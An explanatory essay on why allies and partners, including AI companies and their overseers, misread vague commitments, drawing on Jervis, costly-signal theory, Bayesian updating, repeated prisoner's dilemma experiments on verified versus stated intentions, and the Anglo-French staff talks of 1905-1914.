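# How partners misread ambiguous commitments, and what verification corrects

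## How a vague promise is misread and what a check can correct

Two governments agree at a summit that each "will support" the other if a neighbour attacks. One delegation tells its cabinet to expect troops, while the other tells its cabinet that it has promised money and a favourable vote at the United Nations.

Misreading of vague promises is a standing problem in alliances and arms control and, more recently, in dealings between AI companies and the governments and outside testers who rely on their promises. A misunderstanding can last for years because both sides keep cooperating until some event calls for the promised support. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) complained that diplomatic historians had described individual episodes while students of international relations generally ignored the subject, and he proposed fourteen hypotheses about how states misjudge one another's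 intentions. Checking the other side's conduct may correct a partner who has read too much into a promise, but only if the promise was definite enough to check conduct against and the partner believes the result.

### Terms

A *partner* is a state, company or institute that cooperates with another on a shared aim, and an *ally* is a partner in a security relationship, written or not. A *signal* is any statement or action from which another party infers what the sender intends. A *commitment* is a signal that others are entitled to treat as binding the sender's future conduct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, defines a commitment more narrowly as a pledge to do or not to do something in the future, and calls it credible when the other side believes that the pledger will keep it. The broader definition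 suits partners better because much of what they rely on was never a pledge, such as a joint planning session or a silence where they expected an objection. The dispute is then over whether they were entitled to rely on it.

An *ambiguous commitment* is one whose words fit more than one course of action. For example, Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, obliges each member to assist an ally under armed attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary" (quoted in Rubin, 2026, *High, Dry and Allied*). A government could argue that sending either an armoured division or a shipment of medical supplies meets this obligation. *Mixed signals* are signals from one party, often from different officials, that point to different intentions. A *misperception* is a mistaken belief about another party's intentions.

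*Monitoring* means continually collecting information about what a party does. *Verification* means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether that conduct matches a stated commitment. In a nuclear plant, for example, a camera monitors the material, and inspectors study the footage to verify that none is missing. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, may do both.

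### How the error arises

Misreading often starts with the speaker. Jervis proposed that people who have spent a long time on a plan or decision tend to think their message about it will be clear, because they know what to look for in their own words. The receiver, who was not in the meetings, does not. For example, in the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to keep limits on what their bombers hit. Each government knew which limits it was seeking and had its own reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and each wrongly assumed that the other understood this equally well. In laboratory work by Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), experienced negotiators similarly overestimated how well their partners could discern the preferences they were trying to convey.

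According to Jervis, decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, and those theories have more influence when the information is more ambiguous. A listener therefore interprets a vague promise mostly through prior beliefs. Different background knowledge can also lead people to read the same words differently, even when nobody has a theory to defend. On 27 November 1941, officials in Washington advised General Short, at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. They meant an attack from outside, but Short thought they meant sabotage, which his command considered the primary danger. Washington also wrongly believed that he had received the intercepted Japanese messages that made a surprise attack look like a distinct possibility. Short and the Washington officials served the same government, and two different governments would have less background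 knowledge in common.

Jervis doubted that wishful thinking is as common as people suppose. He thought that expectations explain many of the supposed cases better, and that when wishes and expectations conflict, people tend to see what they expect. American officials in the 1960s, for example, would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, yet they read ambiguous evidence as showing the opposite. Jervis also thought that statesmen exaggerate the hostility of others more often than they overlook it. Both points count against the simple explanation that trusting partners misread a vague promise because they hear what they want to hear.

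Jervis did make an exception, which covers most new partnerships. Actors who suddenly find that they share an important interest with others tend to overestimate how much they have in common. He expected this most from states like the United States before 1950, whose beliefs implied that they could cooperate only with "good" states and would have no major conflicts with them. So hope probably works indirectly, in that new partners expect to agree and then read vague words as confirmation.

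A listener can make these errors without being foolish. Jervis pointed out that when a decision is made, the view that later proves wrong may have as much evidence behind it as the correct one, or more. He argued that Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his existing beliefs in much the same way as Chamberlain did. Jervis offered these ideas as hypotheses and chose cases to illustrate them, so his list is useful for identifying kinds of error to look for but is a poor guide to how common each one is.

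Large organisations are also harder to read because several people speak for them at once. Jervis suggested that outsiders see a government as more centralised and coordinated than it is, and that they mistake the foreign ministry's position for the whole government's because most of their information comes from that ministry. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia, without American consent if need be. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority that favoured this policy. Officials on the spot can also ignore their instructions. When Washington and Berlin tried to settle a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, their agents' provocative behaviour got in the way. Each capital tended to assume that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official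 policy.

A partner could clear up many of these misunderstandings with a single question, such as "do you mean troops?", but asking sounds like distrust and may bring a refusal where the vague wording had left some hope. The speaker has little reason to clarify either, since a precise answer would create an obligation or a disappointment. The silence can also be innocent because, according to Jervis, people who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others perceive them accurately, and so see nothing to clear up. The reluctance to ask is more of an inference than the other steps, which rest on psychological experiments or documented episodes.

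### Honest misreading, deliberate vagueness and deception

A disappointed ally often accuses its partner of deception but is frequently wrong. Honest misreading, deception and deliberate vagueness differ in what the speaker wants the listener to believe. In an honest misreading, the speaker has one meaning in mind and thinks the listener has understood it. A deceiver wants the listener to believe something false. A deliberately vague speaker wants to keep more than one reading open. Diplomats call this *constructive ambiguity* when both sides know the wording is vague and accept it so that they can agree on a text despite their differences.

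*Artful paltering* (2016) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, the active use of true statements to create a misleading impression. It distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which means passively leaving out relevant information. It found that paltering is common in negotiations. An official who answers a question about troops with "we have never abandoned a friend" may be telling the truth and still be paltering.

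A speaker may choose vague wording for respectable reasons, later learn that the ally is relying on the most generous reading, and keep quiet. This case is hard to judge because both sides welcomed the wording and it has not changed, yet the speaker's silence now looks much like a lie by omission.

The remedy for a misread promise depends on whether the listener honestly misunderstood it, the speaker was deliberately vague, or the speaker meant to deceive. A direct question will usually clear up an honest misreading. A deliberately vague speaker will give another vague answer, which is at least a hint that the vagueness is intended. A deceiver will give a false answer, so only evidence about the speaker's conduct will help.

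### Why allies leave promises vague

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, traced much of this vagueness to two fears, an idea he credited to Michael Mandelbaum. An ally fears *abandonment*, being left without support, and *entrapment*, being drawn into the other's conflict. Reducing one side's fear can increase the other's. A firm promise reassures the ally who receives it, but an ally who is sure of support may become less willing to compromise and more aggressive, which raises the promiser's risk of having to fight.

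Snyder concluded that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over its adversary. In a crisis, a government wants to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it. Because diplomatic channels leak, it cannot tell the two very different things, so its messages have to be ambiguous. Snyder thought it unlikely that either audience would read them exactly as the sender wished.

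*Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) describes how US officials usually affirm some commitment to defend Taiwan while also expressing support for the "one China" policy. If they openly backed full independence, Taiwan would be more likely to move towards it and China would be more likely to attack. Washington could then have to choose between going to war and letting Taiwan be destroyed.

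A vague promise protects the state that makes it only if the ally recognises that it is vague. Defense Priorities, an institute that argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, warns about "quasi-allies", states that have no defence treaty with the United States but hear friendly talk from its leaders. Such a state may falsely believe that it has American protection, and may then neglect its own defences or provoke its neighbours. The ambiguity then causes the entrapment it was meant to prevent. It is less clear how often this happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have not identified a single war in which the United States fought for an ally that its own commitment had emboldened. However, concern for its reputation and a willingness to adopt allies' interests as its own did contribute to its wars in Korea, Vietnam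 and Libya. Entrapment in the strict sense may therefore be less of a danger than is feared, at least for the United States, although officials' caution in wording commitments could partly explain why scholars have found no such war.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker can make or abandon without penalty. Many scholars have concluded that it conveys little between adversaries, who have strong reasons to bluff. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that it can convey something whenever the two sides' interests overlap. He gives the example of a job applicant who claims many hours of flight experience. If the better-paid job is that of a pilot, the claim is believable even when nobody can check it, because an applicant who lied would have to fly a plane without that experience.

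In Trager's diplomatic case, from 1876, Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Bismarck's government delicately replied that it could not guarantee German neutrality. Although the exchange was private and the language noncommittal, the Russians read it correctly and from then on expected Germany to support Austria. Trager's explanation is that Germany would not have risked a breach with Russia by replying this way if it had cared little about Austria. The same reasoning suggests that partners should be more wary of vague messages they like, because a polite hint of opposition can lose the speaker a friendship, while a warm assurance usually risks nothing until someone asks the speaker to act on it.

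A *costly signal* is one that a party would lose too much by sending if it didn't have the stated intention. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies four kinds of costly signal to AI.

| Kind | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
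| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over a period of time | Sustained verification; accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later, depending on what it does | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek (2020) introduced this classification in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adding the last two kinds to two that scholars already knew. In Quek's experiments, all four improved credibility when the costs were high.

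Tied hands are the kind of signal most exposed to vague wording, because the sender is penalized only if an audience notices the breach and cares about it. If a company publicly promises to act "responsibly" and no one can say what irresponsible conduct would look like, the audience can't identify a breach, and the promise is cheap talk. Sunk costs, by contrast, are informative only if an insincere sender would have refused to pay them, and a rich company might pay either way. CSET cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, so an official can see a sacrifice where the company sees an ordinary expense.

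Even a signal that was convincing when sent can go out of date, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Standard models assume that a state's underlying intentions stay fixed, but leaders change, and so do their aims. Installment costs have an advantage here because a partner that has lost interest can be expected to stop incurring them, and the other side may notice.

### A worked example

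Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a listener should make of a promise and of a later check. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a listener begins with a probability of 0.7 that its partner is committed, in the sense that it really would send help. A committed partner says "we will support you" with probability 0.9. An uncommitted partner says it with probability 0.6, since the words are pleasant and free. Once the listener has heard them, the probability that the partner is committed is

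(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78.

The promise raises the listener's estimate by eight percentage points. A more trusting listener hears the same promise and starts from the same 0.7, but thinks that uncommitted partners say such things only 0.1 of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.63 / 0.66, or 0.95. The arithmetic is correct, and the whole error comes from believing that people rarely talk like that unless they mean it, which in effect treats cheap talk as a costly signal.

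The next step is a check, perhaps a joint exercise to which each side has promised to send a brigade. Committed partners pass it 95% of the time and uncommitted partners 30% of the time. An uncommitted partner is therefore 14 times as likely to fail (70% against 5%). After a failure, the careful listener's odds that the partner is committed fall from 3.5:1 to 1:4, a probability of 0.20. The trusting listener, who started at 21:1, still has odds of 3:2 after the same failure, a probability of 0.60.

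| Evidence so far | Careful listener | Trusting listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the promise | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The promise | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| The promise and one passed check | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| The promise and one failed check | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The promise and two failed checks | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The check corrects the trusting listener, but slowly. After one failure, this listener still thinks the partner is more likely committed than not, and only a second, independent failure convinces them otherwise. If the exercise takes place once a year, the listener spends another year planning around troops who will not come.

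Real listeners may do worse than the two in the example, who both take the failure at face value. Jervis suggested that people can hold on to a belief more easily when contrary evidence arrives bit by bit, since they can dismiss each piece as minor or as an exception. If the trusting listener decides that even committed partners fail such checks 30% of the time, because of bad weather, say, or a budget dispute, one failure lowers the listener's estimate only to 0.90.

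The example also assumes that everyone can recognize a failure. Suppose instead the promise was so loose that an uncommitted partner could pass 90% of the time by sending a few observers and calling it support. A failure would then leave the careful listener at 0.64 and the trusting one at 0.91. If the promise was so vague that nothing would count as failure, both kinds of partner would pass every time. A pass would carry no information, and the two listeners would stay at 0.78 and 0.95 however many checks they ran. They would need a more definite promise rather than more monitoring.

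A check that nobody can fail is also dangerous because the listener may count each pass as confirmation. Jervis's last hypothesis is that people overlook how often evidence that fits their own theory also fits others. Before Germany attacked Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading that way, but expected them to try to break through the blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course was equally consistent with a breakout and an invasion, yet both governments took it as proof that they had been right. As a safeguard, Jervis recommended deciding before events occur what evidence would count for or against a belief. For partners, the natural time to do this is when they draft the promise.

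Type shift also matters in the example. If one in ten committed partners loses its commitment over the following year, and no uncommitted partner becomes committed, the careful listener's estimate should fall from 0.78 to 0.70, its level before the promise.

Any case of this kind raises four questions. What did the speaker say, and on whose authority? How did each side read it at the time? What could the listener have checked, and would any result have counted as a failure? After someone checked, did the listener's belief change, or did the partner's conduct?

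## Experiments on cooperation when intentions are hard to see

In laboratory experiments, economists pay people to play a game in which a friendly act sometimes looks hostile, then vary what the players can see or say. This lets them test, on a very small scale, whether better information changes the outcome. Nobody can test that in a real diplomatic crisis, because it can't be rerun.

The game is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or *defect* (not cooperate). In one common version, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 8, while a player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators therefore earn 6 points each, and two defectors earn zero. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 2 points and the defector gains 8. Defecting leaves a player 2 points better off whatever the other player does,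 so a selfish player who expects to play only once will defect. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, since a player who defects now may earn less in later rounds as a result.

The experimenters then add noise. After each player has chosen, a computer reverses the choice with a fixed probability, often one in eight. The other player sees only the resulting move and can't tell an accident from a deliberate defection.

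### How one accident echoes

Suppose Ann and Bob both play *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. In round 2 Ann chooses to cooperate, but the computer flips her move. Bob sees a defection, so he defects in round 3, while Ann cooperates because Bob cooperated in round 2. In round 4 Ann punishes Bob's defection, and Bob returns to cooperating. They keep taking turns defecting until the computer flips another move, which may restore mutual cooperation or leave both of them defecting.

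*Tit-for-two-tats* is a more forgiving strategy, in which a player defects only after the other has defected twice in a row. If Ann and Bob both play this way, Bob doesn't retaliate for Ann's accidental defection, and both cooperate in the next round.

| Round | Tit-for-tat: Ann, Bob | Points | Tit-for-two-tats: Ann, Bob | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 | Cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 |
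| 2 (Ann's move flipped) | Defect, cooperate | 8, −2 | Defect, cooperate | 8, −2 |
| 3 | Cooperate, defect | −2, 8 | Cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 |
| 4 | Defect, cooperate | 8, −2 | Cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 |
| 5 | Cooperate, defect | −2, 8 | Cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 |
| Total | | 18, 18 | | 32, 22 |

Bob never retaliates in the patient version, yet he finishes with 22 points instead of 18. While two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating in turn, each averages 3 points a round, half of what steady cooperation would earn them.

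Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, call players *lenient* if they don't punish a first defection, and *forgiving* if they return to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving, but this doesn't help Ann and Bob, because each returns to cooperation just as the other starts to punish. One lenient player is enough to stop this echo. Forgiveness matters when accidents happen in consecutive rounds. If the computer flips Ann's moves in both round 2 and round 3, a tit-for-two-tats Bob defects once, in round 4, and both cooperate again in round 5. If they had both followed a lenient but unforgiving rule, which responds to two consecutive rounds with a defection by defecting for ever, the same accidents would have ended cooperation.

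Other players can also exploit leniency. A player who defects in every other round never triggers retaliation from tit-for-two-tats. Without noise, that player averages 7 points a round, while the partner averages 2.

### What players do when they see only the outcome

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play anonymously by computer at a Harvard laboratory. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round and lasted about eight rounds on average. Players then moved on to partners they had not met before. In the main treatments, the computer flipped each move with probability 1/8, and the benefit of a cooperative move was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. Players learned when their own move had been flipped, but not when their partner's had.

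Players cooperated 32% of the time at the lowest benefit, where always defecting is the only *equilibrium*, a pattern of play in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. They cooperated 49%, 61% and 59% of the time at the three higher benefits, where cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

The researchers measured leniency in pairs who had cooperated without a break until one of them defected. At the three higher benefits, the other player went on cooperating in 63% to 67% of such cases. At the lowest benefit, the other player did so in only 29% of cases according to the paper's table, or 17% according to its text. Many players said afterwards that they had taken a partner's first defection for an error. On this evidence, people who know that accidents happen are less prone to the tit-for-tat spiral than the example of Ann and Bob suggests.

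Participants were also more lenient when there was noise. With the benefit of cooperation at four times its cost, leniency was 42% when the computer never flipped a move, 77% when it flipped one in sixteen and 66% when it flipped one in eight. Overall cooperation was 78% without noise and did not measurably fall at the lower flip rate, where it was 82%, but it dropped sharply to 59% at the higher rate.

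Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that between 14% and 29% of players always defected when the error rate was 1/8, depending on the payoffs. In a follow-up, *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) estimated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that people actually used. In the noisy game with the highest benefit, tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.6 points, tit-for-tat 29.0 and constant defection 21.0. Tit-for-tat does nearly as well as the more patient tit-for-two-tats, probably because so many partners were lenient and didn't retaliate in turn.

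In one replication, Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012) with participants at Caltech. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the result as successful, meaning the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

### Verified intentions and stated intentions

If players are lenient because they cannot tell accidents from betrayal, showing them what their partner intended should remove the need to guess. Rand and colleagues tested this with the same error rate of 1/8 and two of the earlier payoff tables, with benefits of 1.5 and 4 times the cost. In the new treatment, the computer showed each player both the move the partner had chosen and the move that resulted, so the partner could not falsify this information.

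Cooperation rose from 32% to 60% at the low benefit and from 59% to 75% at the high one. These levels were close to those in games without noise, 49% and 78%. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players' next moves matched the intention 82% of the time. Players also used simpler strategies, since they no longer needed to look back over several rounds to infer their partner's intentions.

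At the low benefit, when intentions were hidden, constant defection was the only equilibrium and the strategy that earned the most points. Once players could see intentions, cooperation could also be an equilibrium, and constant defection would earn 4.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the best strategies. So the information both calmed people down after accidents and made cooperation worthwhile in a game where it previously had not been. Even so, about 18% of players at the low benefit still always defected, and an estimated 15% followed a strategy that punished defections they knew were accidental.

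A weakness in the study's design is that it compares people who came to the same laboratory at different times. Only 128 of the 338 participants took part in new sessions, and the hidden-intention results came from sessions that Fudenberg and colleagues ran in 2009 and 2010.

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, replaced the computer's information with messages from the players. Their 312 participants, at the University of Nottingham, faced the same error rate and the same 7/8 chance of continuing. Benefits were 1.5 or 2 times the cost. In half the sessions, each player had to send a message with every move, saying in effect "I chose to cooperate" or "I chose to defect". The message always arrived intact, but it was cheap talk in the strict sense, because senders were free to lie and lost no points for doing so.

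| Study | Benefit relative to cost | Cooperation without information on intentions | Cooperation with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rand and colleagues (verified) | 1.5 | 32% | 60% |
| Rand and colleagues (verified) | 4 | 59% | 75% |
| Arechar and colleagues (stated) | 1.5 | 25% | 21% |
| Arechar and colleagues (stated) | 2 | 33% | 44% |

The rows with a benefit of 1.5 are the most comparable, because they had the same payoffs and error rate. Cooperation nearly doubled when intentions were verified but did not rise when they were only stated. With messages, overall cooperation fell from 25% to 21%, which could easily be chance, and first-round cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, which was only marginally significant. Arechar and colleagues therefore overstate the result a little when they describe messages as reducing cooperation in this game.

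Messages did help at a benefit of 2, which fits Trager's argument that cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests overlap. However, players who defected admitted it about 60% of the time in both games. Messages were more truthful overall at the higher benefit (78% against 68%) because more senders were actually cooperating.

When players defected and claimed to have meant well, 24% of the claims were true at the higher benefit and only 8% at the lower benefit. The reported shares imply that without any message, about 10% of defections at the higher benefit were accidents, so a defection followed by this claim was more than twice as likely to have been one. But a player who always believed the claim at the higher benefit would have been wrong about three times in four.

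Players were fairly good at discounting repeated excuses. At the higher benefit, they cooperated 52% of the time with a partner who had cooperated two rounds ago and then defected with an excuse, but only 16% of the time with a partner who had defected with the same excuse in both rounds. They cooperated 29% of the time with a partner who had cooperated and then openly admitted defecting, so an excuse worked better than an admission, at least the first time. More than nine in ten participants sent a false message at some point, but most did so no more than 30% of the time.

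When the partner's last message and last move conflicted, players followed the message in 34% of cases and the move in the rest. In the 2015 experiment, players followed the verified intention over the move in 82% of cases. Players in both studies took their partner's intentions into account, but gave them much more weight when the information did not come from the partner.

The two studies differ in other ways. Nottingham participants cooperated less at the start: with a benefit of 2 and no messages, 47% intended to cooperate in the first round, against 75% in the matching Harvard game. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the participants or the lengths of the games. They also point out that free-form messages often have larger effects than a choice between two set phrases. None of these experiments tested verified and stated intentions side by side, so the size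 of the gap between their effects is uncertain, though its direction at the low benefit is hard to attribute to these other differences.

### Where better monitoring did not raise cooperation

Players can also receive wrong reports of a partner's move, which is a different problem from the move itself going wrong. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) studied this kind of error in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Players' choices were always carried out, but in two of the three treatments the reports of those choices were wrong 10% of the time. Under *perfect monitoring*, players saw each other's actual moves. Under *public monitoring*, both saw the same noisy reports about both players. Under *private monitoring*, each saw only a noisy report about the other and did not know what the other had seen.

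The 2015 discussion-paper version covers 206 participants at New York University. Each game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round, and the benefit of cooperating was 3.8 times the cost. The researchers kept average payoffs the same in all three treatments. The figures below are cooperation rates in the last four games of each session.

| Monitoring | First round | All rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
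| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public, noisy | 73% | 58% |
| Private, noisy | 61% | 46% |

Perfect monitoring produced the same overall rate of cooperation as private monitoring and a significantly lower rate than noisy public monitoring. Theory had given reason to expect private monitoring to do much worse. If Bob receives a bad report about Ann and retaliates, Ann has no idea why. If he ignores the report, Ann may learn that she can defect unpunished. Game theorists can construct equilibria that avoid this problem, but only with finely balanced random strategies that hardly anyone would discover in a laboratory.

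Players coped by being lenient. The most common cooperative strategies under both kinds of noisy monitoring overlooked a first bad report, while those under perfect monitoring did not. Leniency is worth a great deal in these conditions. When both players are cooperating and each report is wrong one time in ten, the chance of at least one bad report in a round is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If both players respond to the first bad public report by defecting for ever, their expected gain, as a share of what unbroken cooperation would bring, is

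(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δε(2 − ε)) = 0.1 / 0.271 = 0.37,

where δ is the chance of another round (0.9) and ε the error rate (0.1). Strict enforcement of this kind would throw away nearly two thirds of the value of the relationship. Perhaps accurate monitoring gained so little because it also took away the benefit of the doubt. A player who knows that a defection was real has less reason to let it pass.

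The games of Fudenberg and colleagues point the same way, since cooperation did not increase when the error rate dropped from one in sixteen to zero. However, an earlier study by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) found that cooperation fell steadily as noise increased, and *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) reports that noise in the payoffs inhibits cooperation. Better information seems most valuable when errors are frequent or when cooperation would not be worthwhile without it. If errors are rare and the relationship is already worth keeping, patience may work nearly as well.

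### When the signal itself needs interpreting

Players in all these games knew exactly what a message or move meant. People communicating in ordinary language do not, and they tend not to notice. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail*, Kruger, Epley, Parker and Ng (2005) had people send one another sarcastic and serious statements by email or by voice. Senders expected recipients to identify the tone about 78% of the time in either medium. Recipients were right about 73% of the time by voice and 56% by email, when guessing would have given 50%.

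Kruger and colleagues suggest that writers hear their own intended tone as they write and find it hard to imagine the words without it. Jervis proposed something similar about officials and their own messages. The writer of an email could have telephoned instead, but a government that sends an ally a carefully vague note has usually decided against saying anything plainer. It may still overestimate how much of its meaning gets through.

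Observers also have to interpret costly signals. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Respondents interpreted Iran's concessions through their existing outlook, whereas standard theory assumes that any observer can see how costly a signal is. Those who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, so the signal drove opinions further apart when it should have brought them together. Unlike the two listeners in the Bayesian example, who gave the same weight to a failed check, these respondents gave different weights to the same costly signal. This suggests that the partners who most need convincing may be the hardest to persuade. However, officials with access to intelligence and professional advice may read such signals differently from the public.

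### From the laboratory to governments and companies

The percentages in these experiments should not be applied outside the laboratory. At Harvard, thirty points were worth one dollar, so a player whose cooperation met with defection lost less than seven cents. Players in the 2012 study took an average of 1.3 seconds to decide. It is easy to be lenient when so little money is at stake, and a government that has just lost a promised weapon or ally has far more at stake. The players were also anonymous. Fudenberg and colleagues told them that they would never learn who the others were, so a liar carried no reputation into the next game. Real partners carry their reputations with them, which may make them more honest than the Nottingham players, although the larger rewards for lying may make them less so.

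Players also knew the error rate, for example that one move in eight would go wrong, so they could work out how suspicious to be. An ally, by contrast, has to guess how often its partner's officials ignore instructions, as officials did in the Samoa dispute, and the partner has a strong incentive to say it happens often.

The logic of the echo carries over better because it depends on each side answering the other's last move, whatever the stakes. One side can break the echo by letting a single offence pass. The difference between verified and stated intentions probably also carries over in direction, but the 2015 result looks more like an upper limit on what verification can do, because the computer had recorded each choice before the noise affected it, while an inspector must infer intentions from conduct, documents and interviews.

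The largest gap between these experiments and ambiguous commitments is that laboratory players both know which button is the cooperative one, so they can disagree only about whether a bad move was deliberate. Partners with an ambiguous commitment may also disagree about which conduct counts as cooperation. Leniency then carries a risk that laboratory players don't face. An ally who treats the first missed delivery as an accident and says nothing may take longer to learn that the partner never thought it had promised a delivery.

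## Britain's unwritten commitment to France, 1905–1914

Britain and France planned together for a war with Germany for more than eight years without agreeing on whether Britain would fight in it. Their partnership, the *Entente Cordiale* of April 1904, settled colonial disputes, and in it Britain also promised diplomatic support for French aims in Morocco. In March 1905 the Kaiser tested that promise by visiting Tangier and honoring the Moroccan sultan as an independent sovereign.

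### Two records of one conversation

On 17 May 1905 Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, discussed the German pressure with Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London. *The Anglo-French Military and Naval Staff Conversations, 1906-1914* (Bider, 1956) compares the reports the two men wrote afterwards. Lansdowne wrote that he had urged the two governments to keep each other fully informed and, as far as possible, to discuss in advance any contingencies they might face. Cambon wrote that Lansdowne had offered to agree on measures with France if the situation became worrying. Cambon also wrote that he then suggested telling Paris that Britain would be ready to arrange measures with France if there were serious reasons to expect an unjustified attack, and that Lansdowne told him he could.

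Two governments can discuss contingencies without taking on obligations to each other, but agreeing on measures against an attacker comes close to an alliance. Neither man noticed the difference until a week later, and according to Bider their efforts to correct the confusion, especially Cambon's, only made it worse. Delcassé, the French foreign minister, completely misunderstood what Britain was proposing, with disastrous results for himself, and resigned in June. Asking usually clears up an honest misreading, but it failed here, perhaps because Cambon's question already contained the answer he wanted.

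### The staff talks and the letters of 1912

Sir Edward Grey, who succeeded Lansdowne at the end of 1905, soon had to say whether Britain would give France armed support if the Moroccan crisis led to war. As Grey (1914) told the House of Commons on the eve of the First World War, he promised nothing. But he told both the French and the German ambassadors that, in his opinion, the British public would rally to France if war were forced on France over Morocco. The French government accepted this, but pointed out that Britain would be unable to help, even if it wanted to, unless military and naval experts had talked beforehand. Grey agreed and authorised the talks, which began in January 1906, on the understanding that they would not bind either government.

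A general election was under way, and Grey was spending three days a week in his constituency. He consulted Prime Minister Campbell-Bannerman and two senior colleagues, Haldane and Asquith, but not the cabinet, which learned of the military talks with France "much later on". Until then, French staff officers knew more about British planning for a war in France than most British ministers did.

After a second Moroccan crisis, at Agadir in 1911, the cabinet decided to have the status of the talks put in writing. On 22 November 1912 Grey sent Cambon an unofficial letter, and Cambon replied in similar terms. Consultation between experts, Grey wrote, "ought not to be regarded as an engagement that commits either Government to action". He added that the positions of the two fleets were not based on any engagement to cooperate in war. This mattered because France had concentrated its fleet in the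 Mediterranean, leaving its northern and western coasts undefended. Britain redistributed its own navy in 1912 and no longer kept a Mediterranean fleet that could deal alone with a combination of other fleets.

The letter contained one obligation: if either government had strong grounds to fear an unprovoked attack from another country, or a threat to the general peace, it would at once discuss with the other whether to act together and what measures to take. This is close to the formula that Cambon had reported to Paris in 1905. The wording is fairly precise for a diplomatic text, since it commits each government only to a discussion. The ambiguity came from the circumstances around it, above all the war plans and the undefended French coast.

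### What each side believed, 31 July to 3 August 1914

By late July 1914 a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia was drawing in Russia and its ally France. Grey's government did not know the terms of the Franco-Russian alliance. On 29 July Grey warned Cambon not to assume that Britain had decided to help. Britain was free of engagements, he said, and would have to decide what its interests required. Cambon replied that Grey had explained the position very clearly, but the next day he invoked the 1912 letters.

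Meanwhile, according to *A Popular History of The Great War*, German leaders informally proposed that Britain stay neutral. In return, a victorious Germany would take no French territory in Europe, and it would respect Belgium's integrity if Belgium did not side against it. Britain refused, and also refused to give Cambon a definite commitment.

On Friday 31 July Cambon again pressed Grey for a reassuring declaration. Asquith, by then prime minister, recorded in *Asquith’s notes, 31 July 1914* that Grey found the interview "rather painful". Grey had to say that Britain was under no obligation and could give no pledges, and that its actions would depend on public opinion and on events, including the Belgian question. Asquith wrote that everybody longed to stand aside. That week Grey also asked Paris and Berlin whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. The French said yes. The German foreign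 minister doubted whether his government could answer, since any reply might disclose part of its plan of campaign, which suggested that the plan might involve Belgium.

The next day the cabinet decided not to send the British Expeditionary Force, the army meant for France. Only a few historians have highlighted this decision, as Young notes in *The Asquith Cabinet and the Decision to send an Expeditionary Force*. Asquith wrote to the head of the army to put on record that the government had never promised the French such a force. That afternoon Sir Henry Wilson, the director of military operations, was at the French embassy, discussing with the military attaché what it would mean if the Germans kept to the Franco-German frontier. Cambon came in, "very bitter, though personally charming", according to Wilson's diary in Century Ireland's *Sir Henry Wilson* (1914).

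Cambon had signed a letter disclaiming any engagement, so he can hardly have thought Britain was legally bound. His bitterness makes more sense if he believed the plans and the fleets had created an obligation of honour. Grey seems to have half agreed. He told the Commons that each member should look into his own heart to judge how far the friendship with France entailed an obligation, and that he judged it by his own feelings.

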